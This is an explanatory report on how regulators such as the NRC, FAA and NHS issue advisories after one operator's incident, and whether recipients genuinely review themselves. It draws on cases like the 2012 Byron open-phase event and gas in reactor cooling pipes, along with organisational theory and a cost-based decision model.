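# Regulator advisories after one operator's incident, and whether they lead other operators to review themselves

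## How one operator's incident becomes a notice to all

When a failure at one nuclear plant, airline or hospital exposes a weakness that others may share, the regulator often sends them all a notice that describes what went wrong and suggests they check for the same problem. Regulators of nuclear power, aviation and health care have done this for decades so that many organisations can learn from one organisation's failure. A recipient may search its own equipment or just file the notice, and it can be hard to tell from outside which it did.

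An *operator* is an organisation that runs a hazardous activity, and a *licensee* is an operator that needs a licence to do so. An *advisory* is a notice in which a regulator describes a problem to a whole class of operators and suggests a check, without requiring a reply. A *required-response notice* also goes to a whole class, but each recipient must report back in writing what it found or did. *Operating experience* is the nuclear industry's term for information from events at any plant that others can learn from.

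### The event at Byron

On 30 January 2012 an insulator broke in the switchyard of Byron Station, a nuclear plant in Illinois, and a conductor came loose from the 345-kilovolt line that fed Unit 2 from the grid. Each conductor carries one of the three phases of grid power that large motors need, so Unit 2 was left with only two. The reactor shut down automatically, and all four pumps that circulate water through the core tripped on excess current.

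The plant had emergency diesel generators for a loss of grid power, but they did not start at first. Each safety bus (the shared conductor that feeds a group of safety equipment) had two voltage relays, one between phases A and B and the other between B and C, and the protection would disconnect the grid only if both readings were low. When phase C was lost, the A–B reading stayed normal. The safety equipment therefore stayed connected to the faulty supply for about eight minutes, until the control room staff switched a meter to the other pairs of phases, saw the fault and opened the breakers by hand, after which the diesels started. This account comes from *Bulletin 2012-01*, issued by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2012), which licenses the country's reactors.

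*Information Notice 2012-03* (NRC, 2012) describes earlier cases at other plants. In 2005 a phase stood open for about 21 days on a line serving FitzPatrick and Nine Mile Point, two neighbouring plants in New York State, and in 2007 another stood open for 26 days at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania. Staff at these plants routinely tested offsite power, but the tests relied on voltage, which a transformer on a lightly loaded line can hold up even when a conductor is missing. FitzPatrick then added a current reading to its test, and Nine Mile Point added an alarm. The plants had filed their event reports by early 2008, but Byron's relays still had the flaw four years later.

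### From the plant's report to the regulator's notice

US rules oblige a licensee to notify the NRC promptly of such an event and then to send a written report. These reports flow into a pool with inspection findings, suppliers' defect reports, foreign events and notes from daily calls with the NRC's regional offices. The NRC's *NRR Reactor Operating Experience Program* (2019), an office instruction whose earlier editions go back to before Byron, sets out how staff sort the pool. A team called the Clearinghouse meets regularly and gives each item one of two grades:

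- Level 1 is for items that seem neither significant for safety nor likely to affect other plants. They usually end as summary e-mails to NRC specialists.
- Level 2 is for items that may be either, and that need further evaluation. One trigger is numerical: a chance of at least one in a million that an event of this kind would go on to damage the core. Others call for judgement, such as a new kind of failure, an unexpected plant response or a pattern of similar events.

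For a Level 2 item, the NRC typically appoints an issue manager, who gathers facts, consults specialists and recommends what to do. A branch chief then decides. The options range from an internal message to a notice to the industry, a binding order or, rarely, a new rule. The NRC aims to screen and pass on more than 90% of items within 10 days and all of them within 30.

The NRC first used its mildest public instrument for Byron, an information notice issued on 1 March 2012, 31 days after the event. It wrote that recipients should review the information "for applicability to their facilities" and consider action, but it required no specific action or written response. Issuing such a notice takes little effort, and a branch chief can approve one under the 2009 edition of *Management Directive 8.18* (NRC, 2009).

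On 27 July the agency followed with a bulletin, a notice that licensees must answer. A bulletin needs approval from senior office management, a review by a committee that scrutinises new demands on licensees, and a paper to the commissioners, although in urgent cases the reviews may come afterwards. This one went to the licensees of all 104 operating reactors and four new ones, who had 90 days to respond. The agency issued it under 10 CFR 50.54(f), which requires licensees to answer the NRC's questions in writing and under oath so that the agency can decide whether to change, suspend or revoke a licence.

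The NRC asked operators in the bulletin how their plant's protection would detect and respond to the loss of one phase, what would happen to the plant if it did not, and whether their procedures call for staff to check the voltage on all three phases. Operators cannot answer these questions by confirming receipt, because an engineer has to consult the relay drawings. Operators did not have to respond to the NRC in the five months before the bulletin, so it had no systematic way to know how many plants had already looked into the problem.

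### Inside the recipient

An NRC notice is one of many reports a reactor operator receives. Entergy, which ran several US reactors, listed information notices as an input to its operating-experience procedure, along with suppliers' bulletins and defect reports, daily event reports, and documents from the industry's own institute.

The operator first decides whether a notice applies to it, a step called *applicability screening*. An early-1990s instruction at Calvert Cliffs Nuclear Power Plant in Maryland directed reviewers to research each event as needed or recommend further investigation, and to forward the result to the appropriate staff. If the notice applies, someone (typically the engineer for the relevant system) gets the task and a due date. The item closes when that person records an answer and a supervisor accepts it. According to Lochbaum (2013), in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit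 #10*, a public guide from the Union of Concerned Scientists, plants also work applicable notices into their training and procedures.

Screening matters a great deal because a notice marked "not applicable" goes no further. The Byron incident shows how a screener could wrongly dismiss one. Byron's safety buses drew on the grid all the time, so the broken line affected them immediately. At many other plants, the main generator feeds the safety buses during normal operation, and the grid connection stands by with little or no load. A screener there could have truthfully written "our configuration differs from Byron's" and closed the item. But as the NRC (2023) later explained in its closure notice for the bulletin, an open phase on a standby line can go unnoticed for weeks, until an emergency shifts the plant's safety loads onto that line.

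Under the NRC's procedure for inspecting how plants find and fix problems, inspectors are to evaluate the licensee's use of operating experience, focusing on risk-significant issues. An inspector therefore may or may not review the file on a given notice.

### What the answers to the bulletin changed

Arizona Public Service (2012), which runs the Palo Verde plant, replied on the ninetieth day. Dominion, replying for seven reactors, wrote that its circuits would disconnect the grid if the incoming voltage was lost or fell evenly across the phases. It added that it was following the industry's efforts to find a relay scheme for an open phase, which suggests it had no such scheme itself. In February 2013 the NRC summarized the replies, reporting that an open phase could affect one or both trains of safety-related buses at the operating plants.

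The bulletin's compulsory questions revealed a shared weakness within seven months, but the repair took another decade. In October 2013 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, sent the NRC a voluntary plan with a deadline of December 2017. The deadline slipped to 2018 and then to 2019 because monitoring showed that the new detection systems would have disconnected healthy lines. About 65% of operating reactors ended up with an option the industry added in 2019, which replaced automatic disconnection with an alarm and a manual response. NRC staff accepted it after concluding that automatic action would add no substantial protection. The NRC closed the bulletin on 6 March 2023, eleven years after the event. By then, twelve of the reactors that had received the bulletin had shut down permanently without resolving the problem.

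### Three kinds of response

Outsiders seldom see what the recipient of a notice meant to do, but they can see the evidence its work left behind, which varies. In a hypothetical case, one hospital's backup generator fails to start during a power cut because a technician left its fuel valve closed after the monthly test. The regulator then sends a notice to all hospitals, suggesting that each check its fuel valve.

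At Hospital A, the facilities manager logs the notice, forwards it to two colleagues and signs it off. This is *formal compliance*, which means logging, forwarding or signing off a notice without a search that could find the problem. It leaves a record consisting of a date, a distribution list and a signature.

A technician at Hospital B checks the generator, sees that the valve is open, and records this with the date. This is a *literal check*, a review that covers only the exact circumstances named in the notice and not the weakness behind them.

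At Hospital C an engineer lists everything that the monthly test moves and goes through the list. The valve is open. The control switch, however, still stands at "manual", so the generator would not have started by itself. Here the hospital has done an *internal review*: a search of its own equipment, records or practice that could find the problem described in the notice. It leaves a list of what staff examined, a finding that the regulator never mentioned, and a repair order. (Strictly, Hospital B has done an internal review too, of the narrowest sort, and Hospital B may well have a switch in the wrong position.)

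All three hospitals can reply "completed". To tell them apart, an outsider has to ask what each one examined and whether the examination would have revealed the fault if it had been there. The second requirement is harder to meet. Staff at FitzPatrick and Beaver Valley did their voltage tests, but those tests could not have found the broken conductor.

A short file does not prove that compliance was merely formal, because a hospital with no generator can rightly close a notice about generators in a minute. Such a file is adequate if the log contains a reason that someone else could verify.

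### What each notice asks and who checks

Regulators differ in how much of this they try to monitor. The table covers the main instruments of the NRC, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, and the National Health Service (NHS) in England.

| Notice | What the regulator asks | Is an answer due? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC information notice | Review for applicability, consider action | No | NRC inspectors may sample the plant's use of operating experience |
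| NRC generic letter | Information, analysis or action on a technical issue, normally after public comment on a draft | Yes, in writing | NRC staff read the replies and may inspect |
| NRC bulletin | Information, analysis or action on an urgent issue, without public comment | Yes, in writing | NRC staff read the replies and may inspect |
| NRC order | A specified action, as a binding requirement | As the order lays down | NRC inspectors, with enforcement powers |
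| FAA information for operators | Awareness of useful but less urgent information | No | No routine check |
| FAA safety alert for operators | Voluntary action on important, often urgent safety information | No | The operator itself; the alert adds no duties for inspectors |
| FAA airworthiness directive | A binding inspection, repair or limit for a type of aircraft or part | Only where the directive calls for a report, but the operator must keep a record of compliance | FAA inspectors, from maintenance records |
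| NHS National Patient Safety Alert | A set of actions by a deadline | Yes, a status entry in a national online system | A senior executive signs off; the health inspectorate may ask for evidence |

In this report, information notices, information for operators and safety alerts for operators are advisories, while generic letters and bulletins are required-response notices. Orders and airworthiness directives legally bind their recipients. The NHS alert is an odd case because recipients must respond, but the response may be only a status such as "action completed", with no account of what anyone found.

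The NRC's 2009 directive requires staff, when they close a bulletin or generic letter, to review whether recipients responded adequately and whether the notice gave a sufficient basis for regulatory decisions. The directive exempts information notices from this review. The FAA is even more hands-off. In its 2006 order *Safety Alerts for Operators*, the agency left operators responsible for acting on the alerts and promised its inspectors no extra work. This arrangement came under scrutiny after a Colgan Air flight crashed in 2009.

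Regulators can also move from weaker to stronger notices over years, as the NRC did when it followed advisories on gas pockets in emergency cooling pipes with a generic letter.

### The objection that voluntary notices are hidden rules

Operators have long complained that the voluntary notices are in practice mandatory. In June 1998 the Senate Committee on Appropriations took up the complaint, writing that the NRC often imposed requirements by informal means that circumvented the law, such as "generic communications that reactor operators feel obligated to follow". The NRC reprinted the passage in *RIS 99-001* (1999), a summary of changes to its notices.

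A US agency that wants to bind a whole industry must normally publish a proposed rule, take comments and respond to them. Under its backfit rule, the NRC must also show that a new requirement for an existing plant would substantially improve safety at a justifiable cost, unless the change is necessary for adequate protection or for compliance with existing rules. A letter that only "requests" an action could skip both procedures, yet the operator may feel obliged to comply because the NRC can take away its licence.

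That August, NEI urged the NRC to apply the backfit rule more strictly and more widely, and to stop duplicating the industry's own programmes. At later meetings, its representatives complained that the NRC demanded sworn answers whether or not the issue was important, and relied too often on the compliance exception. NEI also wanted the NRC to request sworn answers only about information that plants already had, and only on matters serious enough to put a licence at risk.

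Travers (1999), in *Revisions to Generic Communication Program*, replied for the NRC staff as their executive director. He wrote that a generic communication cannot legally impose a requirement; only a rule or an order can. He acknowledged that licensees still felt obliged to comply, which was why internal procedure already required staff to treat any requested action as a potential backfit. He agreed that staff would define each type of notice more clearly, get senior approval early, try other ways of getting information before demanding sworn answers, and compare costs and benefits in simplified form even when invoking the compliance exception. He rejected NEI's proposed limits on sworn requests, and observed that the NRC had begun citing the regulation partly because the industry had once criticised it for not citing any.

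According to the paper, the dispute led staff to talk to the industry earlier, and they then dropped some planned notices because the industry offered initiatives of its own that they found acceptable. Travers recalled that utilities used to dislike such initiatives because they could usually pass the cost of formal regulatory action on to ratepayers, but not the cost of voluntary work.

The Byron bulletin suggests that the line between asking and requiring remained unclear. The 2009 directive bars the NRC from requiring actions in a bulletin, yet the agency listed among the 2012 bulletin's purposes "to require" that licensees comprehensively verify their compliance with existing design rules. The agency could argue that this added no new requirement. Later the commissioners rejected a staff proposal for a special enforcement policy on open phases and told staff to verify that each licensee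 had carried out the industry's voluntary plan.

In aviation, the National Air Transportation Association, which represents aviation businesses including charter operators, wrote to the FAA to object to a sentence in its safety alerts. The sentence stated that the content should be especially valuable to air carriers in meeting their "statutory duty" to provide the highest possible degree of safety. AVweb, an aviation news site, reported that the association read this as a hint that a carrier that ignored a recommendation might be in breach of its obligations. The association also pointed out that carriers had to name a person to receive the alerts. The FAA's 2006 order describes the recommended actions as nonregulatory and voluntary, but the sentence was still on the FAA's *Safety Alerts for Operators (SAFOs)* page in May 2026.

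These complaints come from trade bodies with an interest in fewer demands, so they are weak evidence of how binding the notices are. But they make it unlikely that operators ignore advisories. Operators who feel obliged to respond may still do so only with paperwork.

### What the industry's own bodies add

The nuclear industry also shares lessons from incidents through its own organisations. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and after Chernobyl the world's operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). The *SEE-IN Program Description* explains how INPO's event-sharing network works. INPO tracks the reports that plants send to the NRC, analyses what action is needed, investigates some events in the field, and sends out the results and follows them up. WANO does the same work internationally,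 which matters because plants in different countries can have the same weaknesses. While the US industry was working on Byron's fault, the NRC noted a similar event at Bruce in Canada and the loss of two phases at Forsmark in Sweden.

Both bodies also run peer reviews, in which experienced staff from other plants visit, watch the work and report to the plant's managers. A visiting engineer who knows relays can ask a colleague what changed after Byron, and will probably notice a weak answer faster than an inspector reading a closed file would.

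Plants speak frankly to INPO and WANO because the findings stay inside the membership. In one procedure on operating experience, the NRC tells its inspectors that they may review INPO documents to check a plant's process, but should not name the documents or discuss INPO's findings, recommendations and corrective actions in their inspection reports. Some of the best evidence on whether plants review themselves after a notice is therefore probably in files the public cannot read.

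## Theory: why an operator searches, or only signs

Because so many of the files are closed to outsiders, it helps to know what researchers would expect an operator to do when it receives an advisory, and why. Some would expect it to learn from the other operator's accident. Others describe how competent, well-meaning organisations can end up signing a response without reviewing themselves.

### Learning from someone else's failure

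An operator cannot learn much about rare failures from its own history, so it has to learn about them almost entirely from other plants. Suppose a fault appears once in every 1,000 years of reactor operation. A single reactor with a 40-year life then has about a 4% chance of ever having the fault, while it would appear about once a decade in a fleet of 104 reactors.

Researchers divide organisational learning into creating knowledge from experience, retaining it in tools, routines and people, and transferring it to others. An advisory is one way to transfer it. If advisories work, operators search their plants after receiving one, and search hardest where their plants most resemble the one that failed. Repeats of the event should then become rarer, a prediction researchers have tested on accident statistics. It would count against the theory if repeats continued at the same rate, or if operators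 with the same equipment as the failed plant searched no more than others.

Lessons do not transfer between operators just because the information is available. According to a chapter in the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), similar incidents at other plants had already yielded information that could have prevented the Three Mile Island accident, but neither the plant nor the industry had built it into operating practice. *Improving organisational safety through better learning from incidents and accidents* (Drupsteen-Sint, 2014) divides the necessary follow-up to an incident into five phases. If each phase had a 90% chance of going well (again an invented figure), all five would go well only 59% of the time.

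### "That could not happen here"

Cook and Woods, in *Distancing Through Differencing*, describe a chemical fire that broke out during machine maintenance in the clean room of a large factory making high-technology products. Automatic systems detected the fire, shut off the chemicals and put it out. The organisation was effective by almost any standard, but its managers, safety officers and workers had taken a narrow view of a precursor event. They had concentrated on the differences, some real and some imagined, between the place where it happened and their own. Cook and Woods call this habit *distancing through differencing*.

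The habit of distancing does harm when operators screen advisories for applicability. A screener with this habit will close the notice by citing a true but irrelevant difference, such as that the other plant is abroad or that its crew had less training. The imagined screener who wrote that the plant's configuration differed from Byron's had a better reason but was still wrong, because the difference only delayed the consequences. A difference justifies closing a notice only if it breaks the chain of causes that led to the accident.

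Most operators receive many notices that do not concern them, so a high share of "not applicable" entries is weak evidence of distancing. A second engineer could test for it better by reopening a sample of the closed items and looking for the fault. If the engineer found next to nothing, the screeners were probably judging well, and the theory would be doubtful for that operator. Cook and Woods rely on a single case in which the discounted warning turned out to matter, so they cannot show how often staff rightly discount a warning.

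### A procedure kept apart from the work

Sociologists have a less psychological explanation. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue that organisations adopt much of their formal structure, meaning their offices, policies and procedures, because laws, professions and public opinion treat it as what a responsible organisation has, and not to coordinate their work, as was usually assumed. They call these expectations myths because people take them for granted whether or not anyone has checked that they work. A company may hire economists whose analyses nobody reads or believes, because the analyses reassure investors and let managers show, after a failure, that they followed a prudent procedure.

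The general rules often fit the work badly, and monitoring the fit closely "merely makes public a record of inefficiency and inconsistency". The organisation therefore lets its work diverge from the rules, which Meyer and Rowan call *decoupling*. Managers delegate the work to professionals and avoid examining the results closely, and everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith. Meyer and Rowan write that government agencies and accrediting bodies also tend to accept an organisation's categories at face value, because this is more stable than relying on inspection.

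An operating-experience procedure is an obvious candidate for this treatment. An operator without one would look negligent, and a complete log makes a good defence after an accident. If Meyer and Rowan are right, operators in one industry would have very similar procedures and prompt sign-offs but differ greatly in what their engineers examine. Few would keep figures on how often a review of a notice finds anything. Regulators would be content with statuses, such as those English hospitals enter themselves when they close an alert.

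Decoupling can also hide good work. Meyer and Rowan insist that the displays of confidence are "in no way fraudulent", and that committed staff make things work backstage, often by informal means. An engineer may read a notice, ring a colleague at the plant that had the accident, go and look at the relay, and write one word in the log. So the theory implies only that the file is a poor guide to what signers did, not that they did nothing. The strongest evidence against it would be a close match between files and work, with independent inspectors consistently finding fewer faults at plants with more thorough files.

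The 1977 paper is an argument with examples, many of them from schools and hospitals, and Meyer and Rowan offer their propositions as hypotheses for others to test. They also limit its reach, expecting inspection to be real and structure to follow the work where customers can easily judge the product. Nuclear plants only partly meet this condition, because anyone can meter the electricity but nobody can see from outside whether a protective relay would work in an emergency. Decoupling should therefore be worst for notices about hidden weaknesses like this, and mild for notices about things that a simple test can settle.

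Some theorists think the gap between paper and practice has since narrowed. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, reviewed the research on decoupling and found growing pressure on organisations to do what they say, as demands for accountability and transparency spread. They point to a different gap, in which an organisation carries out its policy but the policy does little to achieve its purpose. The literal check is an example, as are the voltage tests at FitzPatrick and Beaver Valley. If Bromley and Powell are right, stricter auditing of advisories will produce fewer empty signatures and many more literal checks. If audited operators also began to report faults that the notice had not described, that would be evidence against their view.

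### Ritualism

The sociologist Robert K. Merton sorted people by whether they accept a society's goals and whether they accept its approved means of reaching them. He used *ritualism* to describe following the approved means after giving up the goals. Regulation scholars adopted the term for organisations that meet every procedural demand but no longer ask what the procedures are for.

Ritualism and decoupling look alike from a distance because both leave a signed log, but operators should react differently to an inspector in each case. A decoupled organisation has something to protect and, as Meyer and Rowan propose, tries to keep inspection to a minimum. A ritualist may welcome the inspector because the paperwork is in order, and will answer a request for more with more paperwork. Ritualism therefore predicts that audits of paperwork will lengthen the files and leave the number of faults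 found unchanged. A rise in faults found would count against it. To see past the paperwork, an inspector has to pick one notice and ask an engineer to show what they opened, measured or read.

### A decision rule

None of these theories indicates how large an audit or a penalty would have to be to change an operator's behaviour. A comparison of costs does, though it leaves out much of what the sociologists describe. An operator that cares only about its own expected costs will search if

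p × q × (H − d) > c

where:

- p is its estimate of the chance that it has the fault;
- q is the chance that a search would find the fault if it is there;
- H is the expected harm avoided by finding it;
- d is the cost of having found it, through shutdown, disclosure or liability;
- c is the cost of searching.

The operator pays c whether or not it finds a fault. With probability p × q it finds one, avoiding H but bearing d. H is the expected loss from leaving the fault in place, so if the fault has a 1% chance of causing a $500 million accident, H is $5 million. These figures and those that follow are illustrative.

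If p = 0.1, q = 0.8, H = $5 million, d = $1 million and c = $200,000, the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.8 × $4 million = $320,000. This exceeds the cost, so the operator searches. If the screener decides that the other plant was rather different and puts p at 0.03, the gain falls to $96,000 and the operator does not search. With the other figures fixed, the break-even value of p is 6.25%. Distancing can therefore stop a search even when no one is careless about the harm.

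The shortfall in the second case is $104,000. The operator will search if audits raise the expected penalty for not searching above that sum. If inspectors examine one file in twenty and always recognise when no search was done, the penalty has to exceed about $2.1 million. A duty to reply does not by itself make the operator search, because it can write "completed" at no cost whether or not it has searched.

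The questions a regulator asks also affect whether an operator searches, because answering them can be part of the search. Engineers consulted the relay drawings to answer the NRC's questions after Byron. If answering such questions took $150,000 of the $200,000 search, finishing it would cost only another $50,000, and the operator with p = 0.03 would do so. A required-response notice may also make the work cheaper for the operator, if Travers was right about which costs utilities could pass on to ratepayers.

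The rule also covers the literal check. Suppose this check costs $20,000 and has a 20% chance of finding the fault, while a full search for the weakness behind the notice costs $200,000 and has an 80% chance. The table gives the expected net gain from each response.

| Operator's estimate p | Signing only | Literal check | Full search | Best for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0 | $60,000 | $120,000 | Full search |
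| 3% | $0 | $4,000 | −$104,000 | Literal check |
| 2% | $0 | −$4,000 | −$136,000 | Signing only |

On these figures the operator only signs when p is below 2.5%, makes a literal check between 2.5% and 7.5%, and searches fully above that. An auditor who penalises only empty files will move the operator in the bottom row to a literal check and no further. This is the shift one would expect from Bromley and Powell's argument, and it can happen without anyone losing their sense of purpose. To get a full search from the operator in the middle row, the auditor must be able to tell a literal check from a full search and attach an expected penalty of more than $108,000 to the literal check.

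The cost of finding out, d, can outweigh everything else. With p at 10%, the operator drops from a full search to a literal check once d passes $2 million, and to a bare signature once d passes $4 million. If d exceeds H, it would refuse even a free search, because it is better off not knowing. A regulator raises d when it punishes faults that operators find themselves as harshly as faults its inspectors find. The operator also counts only the harm to itself. If the accident would do a further $10 million of expected harm to patients or neighbours, a full search with p at 3% gains $336,000 and is well worth making, but the operator still counts only $96,000 of that gain.

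### Where the rule is weak

Operators do not know p, and one thing they use to estimate it, their own record of few incidents, can mislead them. Huber et al. (2009), in *Learning from organizational incidents*, report an audit in which seven researchers spent four days at a chemical company's site. The company had experienced almost no incidents recently, yet the researchers judged it ill-equipped for future risks and for many well-known daily problems. A short visit to one site is weak evidence about operators in general, but a manager there could plausibly have put p near zero.

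Tests that cannot detect the fault do more harm. Suppose an operator starts at p = 10% and runs a routine test that it believes would catch the fault 80% of the time. The test finds nothing, so the operator lowers its estimate to about 2.2% and, on the figures above, signs instead of doing a full search. If the test could not detect the fault, as was the case with the voltage tests on lightly loaded lines, the true chance is still 10%.

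Searches by the other recipients would give better evidence about p. If three of the first ten plants to search find the fault, the eleventh has good reason to look. Each plant therefore has a motive to wait for the others to go first, and if they all wait, none of them gets this evidence. A regulator can end the waiting by requiring every plant to answer at once and publishing how many had the fault.

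The rule also treats an operator as one person with one set of costs, but different people within an operator bear different costs. The engineer's department may pay for the search, the plant manager answers for the shutdown, and the shareholders bear the losses from an accident. Suppose the $5 million of expected harm is spread evenly over twenty years and the manager expects to move on in two. The manager's share of H is $500,000, which is less than d, so the manager would rather not know even though the company would gain from the search. These divisions also block information. Huber et al. found that lessons from incidents stayed within small units and did not spread across the company.

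In *Faking it or muddling through*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews inside and outside 17 multinational corporations and found that firms facing identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a firm responded locally, without coordination, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes emerged without anybody choosing it. The rule can describe the deliberate cases but explains little where nobody weighed the options. In those cases, a regulator may achieve more by asking who is responsible for the notice than by raising the penalty. The study covered stakeholder pressure in general, so it is only indirect evidence on safety notices.

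Professional norms are the hardest factor to include in the rule. Some engineers will open the cabinet even when the rule predicts they won't, because they could not sign the form otherwise. One could add a term for pride or shame, but nobody can measure it, so the rule could then explain any result. It is safer to use the rule only to predict direction. Other things equal, searches should be more common where finding a fault costs less and where someone checks. If searches were equally common everywhere, the rule would be wrong about what drives them.

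Braithwaite (2018), a criminologist who has written about ritualism in regulation, would distrust the rule more than that. He argues that deterrence fails when it rests on simple theories such as rational choice, and he concedes that the evidence that it reduces crime is thin. He still keeps a role for it, because several weak methods can make up for one another's weaknesses. But he is writing about crime, and a licensee with lawyers and a compliance budget probably calculates more than most offenders do.

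According to Meyer and Rowan, the audit has another drawback, because inspection violates the assumption that everyone is competent and acting in good faith, and so lowers morale and confidence. The $104,000 penalty was calculated for an operator that would otherwise not search at all. An engineer who already searches out of professional habit might respond to the same audit by doing only what the auditor will check.

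## Regulators' records of notices and replies

Regulators' files allow a rough test of these theories because, for some hazards, a regulator first informed operators, sometimes for many years, and then required the same operators to reply. The longest such record concerns gas in the cooling pipes of American reactors.

### How gas disables a pump

A reactor's emergency cooling systems inject water if the reactor loses its cooling water. Their pipes should be full of water, but gas gets in when workers trap air while refilling a pipe after maintenance, when nitrogen leaks from pressurised tanks, or when hot water seeps past a closed valve and turns to steam. The gas collects at high points, under valves and inside pump casings.

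A pump pushes water with a spinning impeller, and a small bubble passes through it with no noticeable effect. *Avoiding Bad Nuclear Gas* (Lochbaum, 2016) explains that a large bubble lets the impeller spin freely, which stops the flow. The pump can then wreck itself before anyone has time to vent the gas. Plants install several pumps so that one can fail safely, but pumps that share a supply pipe can all draw in the same gas.

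Smaller amounts can also do harm by lowering a pump's pressure until it can no longer force water into the reactor. Starting a pump against a half-empty pipe can cause a violent surge of water, called a water hammer, which may break the pipe's supports. At the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, such a surge opened a relief valve that then failed to close, and both trains of the system that removes heat after shutdown were out of action for six hours.

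### Twenty notices and an industry initiative

By January 2008 the NRC had published 20 information notices, two generic letters and a technical report related to gas accumulation in reactor safety systems (NRC 2008, *Generic Letter 2008-01*). The information notices, issued from 1986 to 2006, required no reply. The NRC supplemented one of them, on gas in high-pressure injection pumps, four times.

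Fourteen of the 20 were already out in May 1997, when hydrogen damaged and disabled two high-pressure injection pumps at Oconee Unit 3 in South Carolina while the plant was cooling down. It would have damaged the third pump too if staff had started it. The NRC's inspection team concluded that the unit had run at power with no working high-pressure injection. The failings it listed included not adequately assessing operating experience, and the NRC proposed fines of $330,000.

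The industry responded with an improvement programme, and the NRC decided that it did not need to take action across the fleet. In a draft of its 2008 letter, the agency wrote that it had based this decision on "the industry actions". In the final version, it changed this to "the anticipated actions", which suggests that the decision relied on work the industry had yet to do.

Plants then reported more than 60 further events. The table shows seven of the eight that the NRC described in the letter.

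| Plant and date | What was wrong | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Dresden 3, July 2001 | Gas in the high-pressure injection piping; a water hammer damaged pipe supports | Staff found a damaged support two weeks after the reactor tripped; an NRC inspector later found a high point that nobody had vented |
| Quad Cities, June 2003 | A core spray pipe about half empty | A routine monthly test |
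| Perry, August 2003 | Gas filled a small pump and its piping | A loss of grid power; staff vented an overlooked high point four weeks later |
| Palo Verde, July 2004 | Gas in the suction piping of all three units | A call from an engineer at another plant |
| Indian Point 2, February 2005 | An injection pump full of gas | The pump proved inoperable, and staff then found gas in several other places |
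| Diablo Canyon, March 2005 | Ten recent cases of gas in the piping | An NRC inspection; inspectors concluded that the plant was managing the symptom and not the cause |
| Palo Verde, October 2005 | Air could enter the emergency cooling system after an accident | An NRC inspection team |

The NRC did not credit any of the eight discoveries to an information notice. This is weaker evidence against the notices than it appears, because the agency chose its examples to justify a stronger demand. It would have had no reason to list a plant that read a notice in 1990, found a gas pocket and removed it.

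### The call to Palo Verde

After a large leak, a plant like Palo Verde first pumps water into the reactor from a tank, then switches to water that has collected in sumps on the floor of the containment building. Palo Verde's sump pipes had contained gas pockets since the units started up in 1986, so in some accidents the plant could have lost its emergency cooling when it made the switch. Routine tests could not have revealed the problem, because they do not draw water from the sumps.

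Palo Verde discovered the problem in an unusual way, after an NRC inspector found it at another plant and an engineer there contacted Palo Verde. By then, the NRC had issued 19 of the 20 information notices. One, from 1988, concerned possible shortcomings of emergency cooling in this same phase of an accident at pressurised-water reactors like Palo Verde's.

The call probably succeeded because it came from a colleague who had just found the fault in similar piping. That was strong evidence that the operator's own plant had it too, and the colleague could also describe where to look, which made the search easier. A written notice could in principle do the same, but a general account of gas problems leaves the reader to work out which pipe to open.

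The NRC classed the problem as yellow, the second most serious of its four grades, and fined the licensee $50,000 for violations that led to it, although the licensee had identified the gas pockets itself. The second discovery in the table came fifteen months later. The licensee had relied on pressure in the containment building to keep its pumps from drawing air out of the emptying tank, but its own recent analysis showed that the pressure could be too low. The NRC team identified the problem, and the licensee declared the emergency cooling inoperable at all three units. Two units had to shut down, and the third was already shut down. The first review may have dealt only with the gas that the caller described, without addressing other ways for gas to reach the same pumps. It is also possible that nothing before the later analysis could have revealed the second fault.

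### What the count of 60 is worth

The record does not show whether the 20 advisories worked. The fleet had about 104 reactors over the decade or so after Oconee, so 60 reports amount to roughly one for every 18 years of reactor operation. The NRC's letter gave no equivalent figure for the years before the notices began, so readers cannot tell from it whether the rate rose or fell. The agency also issued many of the notices in response to new events, so a hazard that kept recurring would prompt more of them however well each one worked.

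The count is also incomplete. In the 2007 draft of the letter, *Managing Gas Intrusion in Emergency Core Cooling, Decay Heat Removal*, NRC staff warned that plants did not have to report many such events. A plant did not have to report a gas-damaged pump if it repaired the pump within the time its licence allowed, typically 72 hours. Sequoyah had experienced at least 40 water hammers in one system, none of which had disabled the system.

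The count would also rise if the notices made engineers look harder, so an early increase in reports could be mistaken for a sign that the notices had failed. The age of the faults is useful evidence because it does not depend on how many plants were looking. The gas at Palo Verde had been there for 18 years, and a pocket at Duane Arnold in Iowa, the one event of the eight that the table leaves out, had been there since the plant first started. Whatever those plants did with the notices, they had not found these faults in all that time.

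The draft also reports that some inspectors found plants with almost no procedure for venting gas and no record of how much they had vented. When inspectors asked for the history, licensees tried to reconstruct it from control room staff's memories, but failed. One licensee at first did not know how to measure the water level in a pipe correctly with ultrasound. Its engineers could have signed off an advisory in good faith without being able to carry out the check.

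The legally required tests were also incomplete at some plants, covering the pipes downstream of the pumps but not those upstream, where gas is generally more dangerous. These plants could therefore pass the tests with gas in the upstream pipes, just as FitzPatrick and Beaver Valley had passed voltage tests that checked the wrong thing.

### The compulsory letter

The NRC issued the generic letter on 11 January 2008. In a press release that day, NRC (2008) quoted Bill Ruland, head of its Division of Safety Systems, on "a steady recurrence of gas accumulation affecting safety systems over the past 10 years". Licensees had nine months to answer in writing and under oath. A licensee that could not meet the deadline had three months to explain what it would do instead and why that was acceptable.

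The agency asked for the results of an evaluation of three cooling systems, covering their design, testing and corrective actions, in enough detail to demonstrate compliance. It also wanted a list of every corrective action the licensee had found necessary, and a schedule for those not yet done. It estimated that a reply would take 300 hours on average, or about seven and a half weeks of one person's work, which suggests it expected more than a statement that the review was complete.

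Staff also enclosed technical guidance on where gas collects, including places that plants commonly overlooked, such as T-junctions, nominally horizontal pipes and the upper parts of valves. They had seen vents that were not at the true high point, vents that existed only on the drawings, and pipes that sloped although the drawings showed them level, all of which a desk review would have missed.

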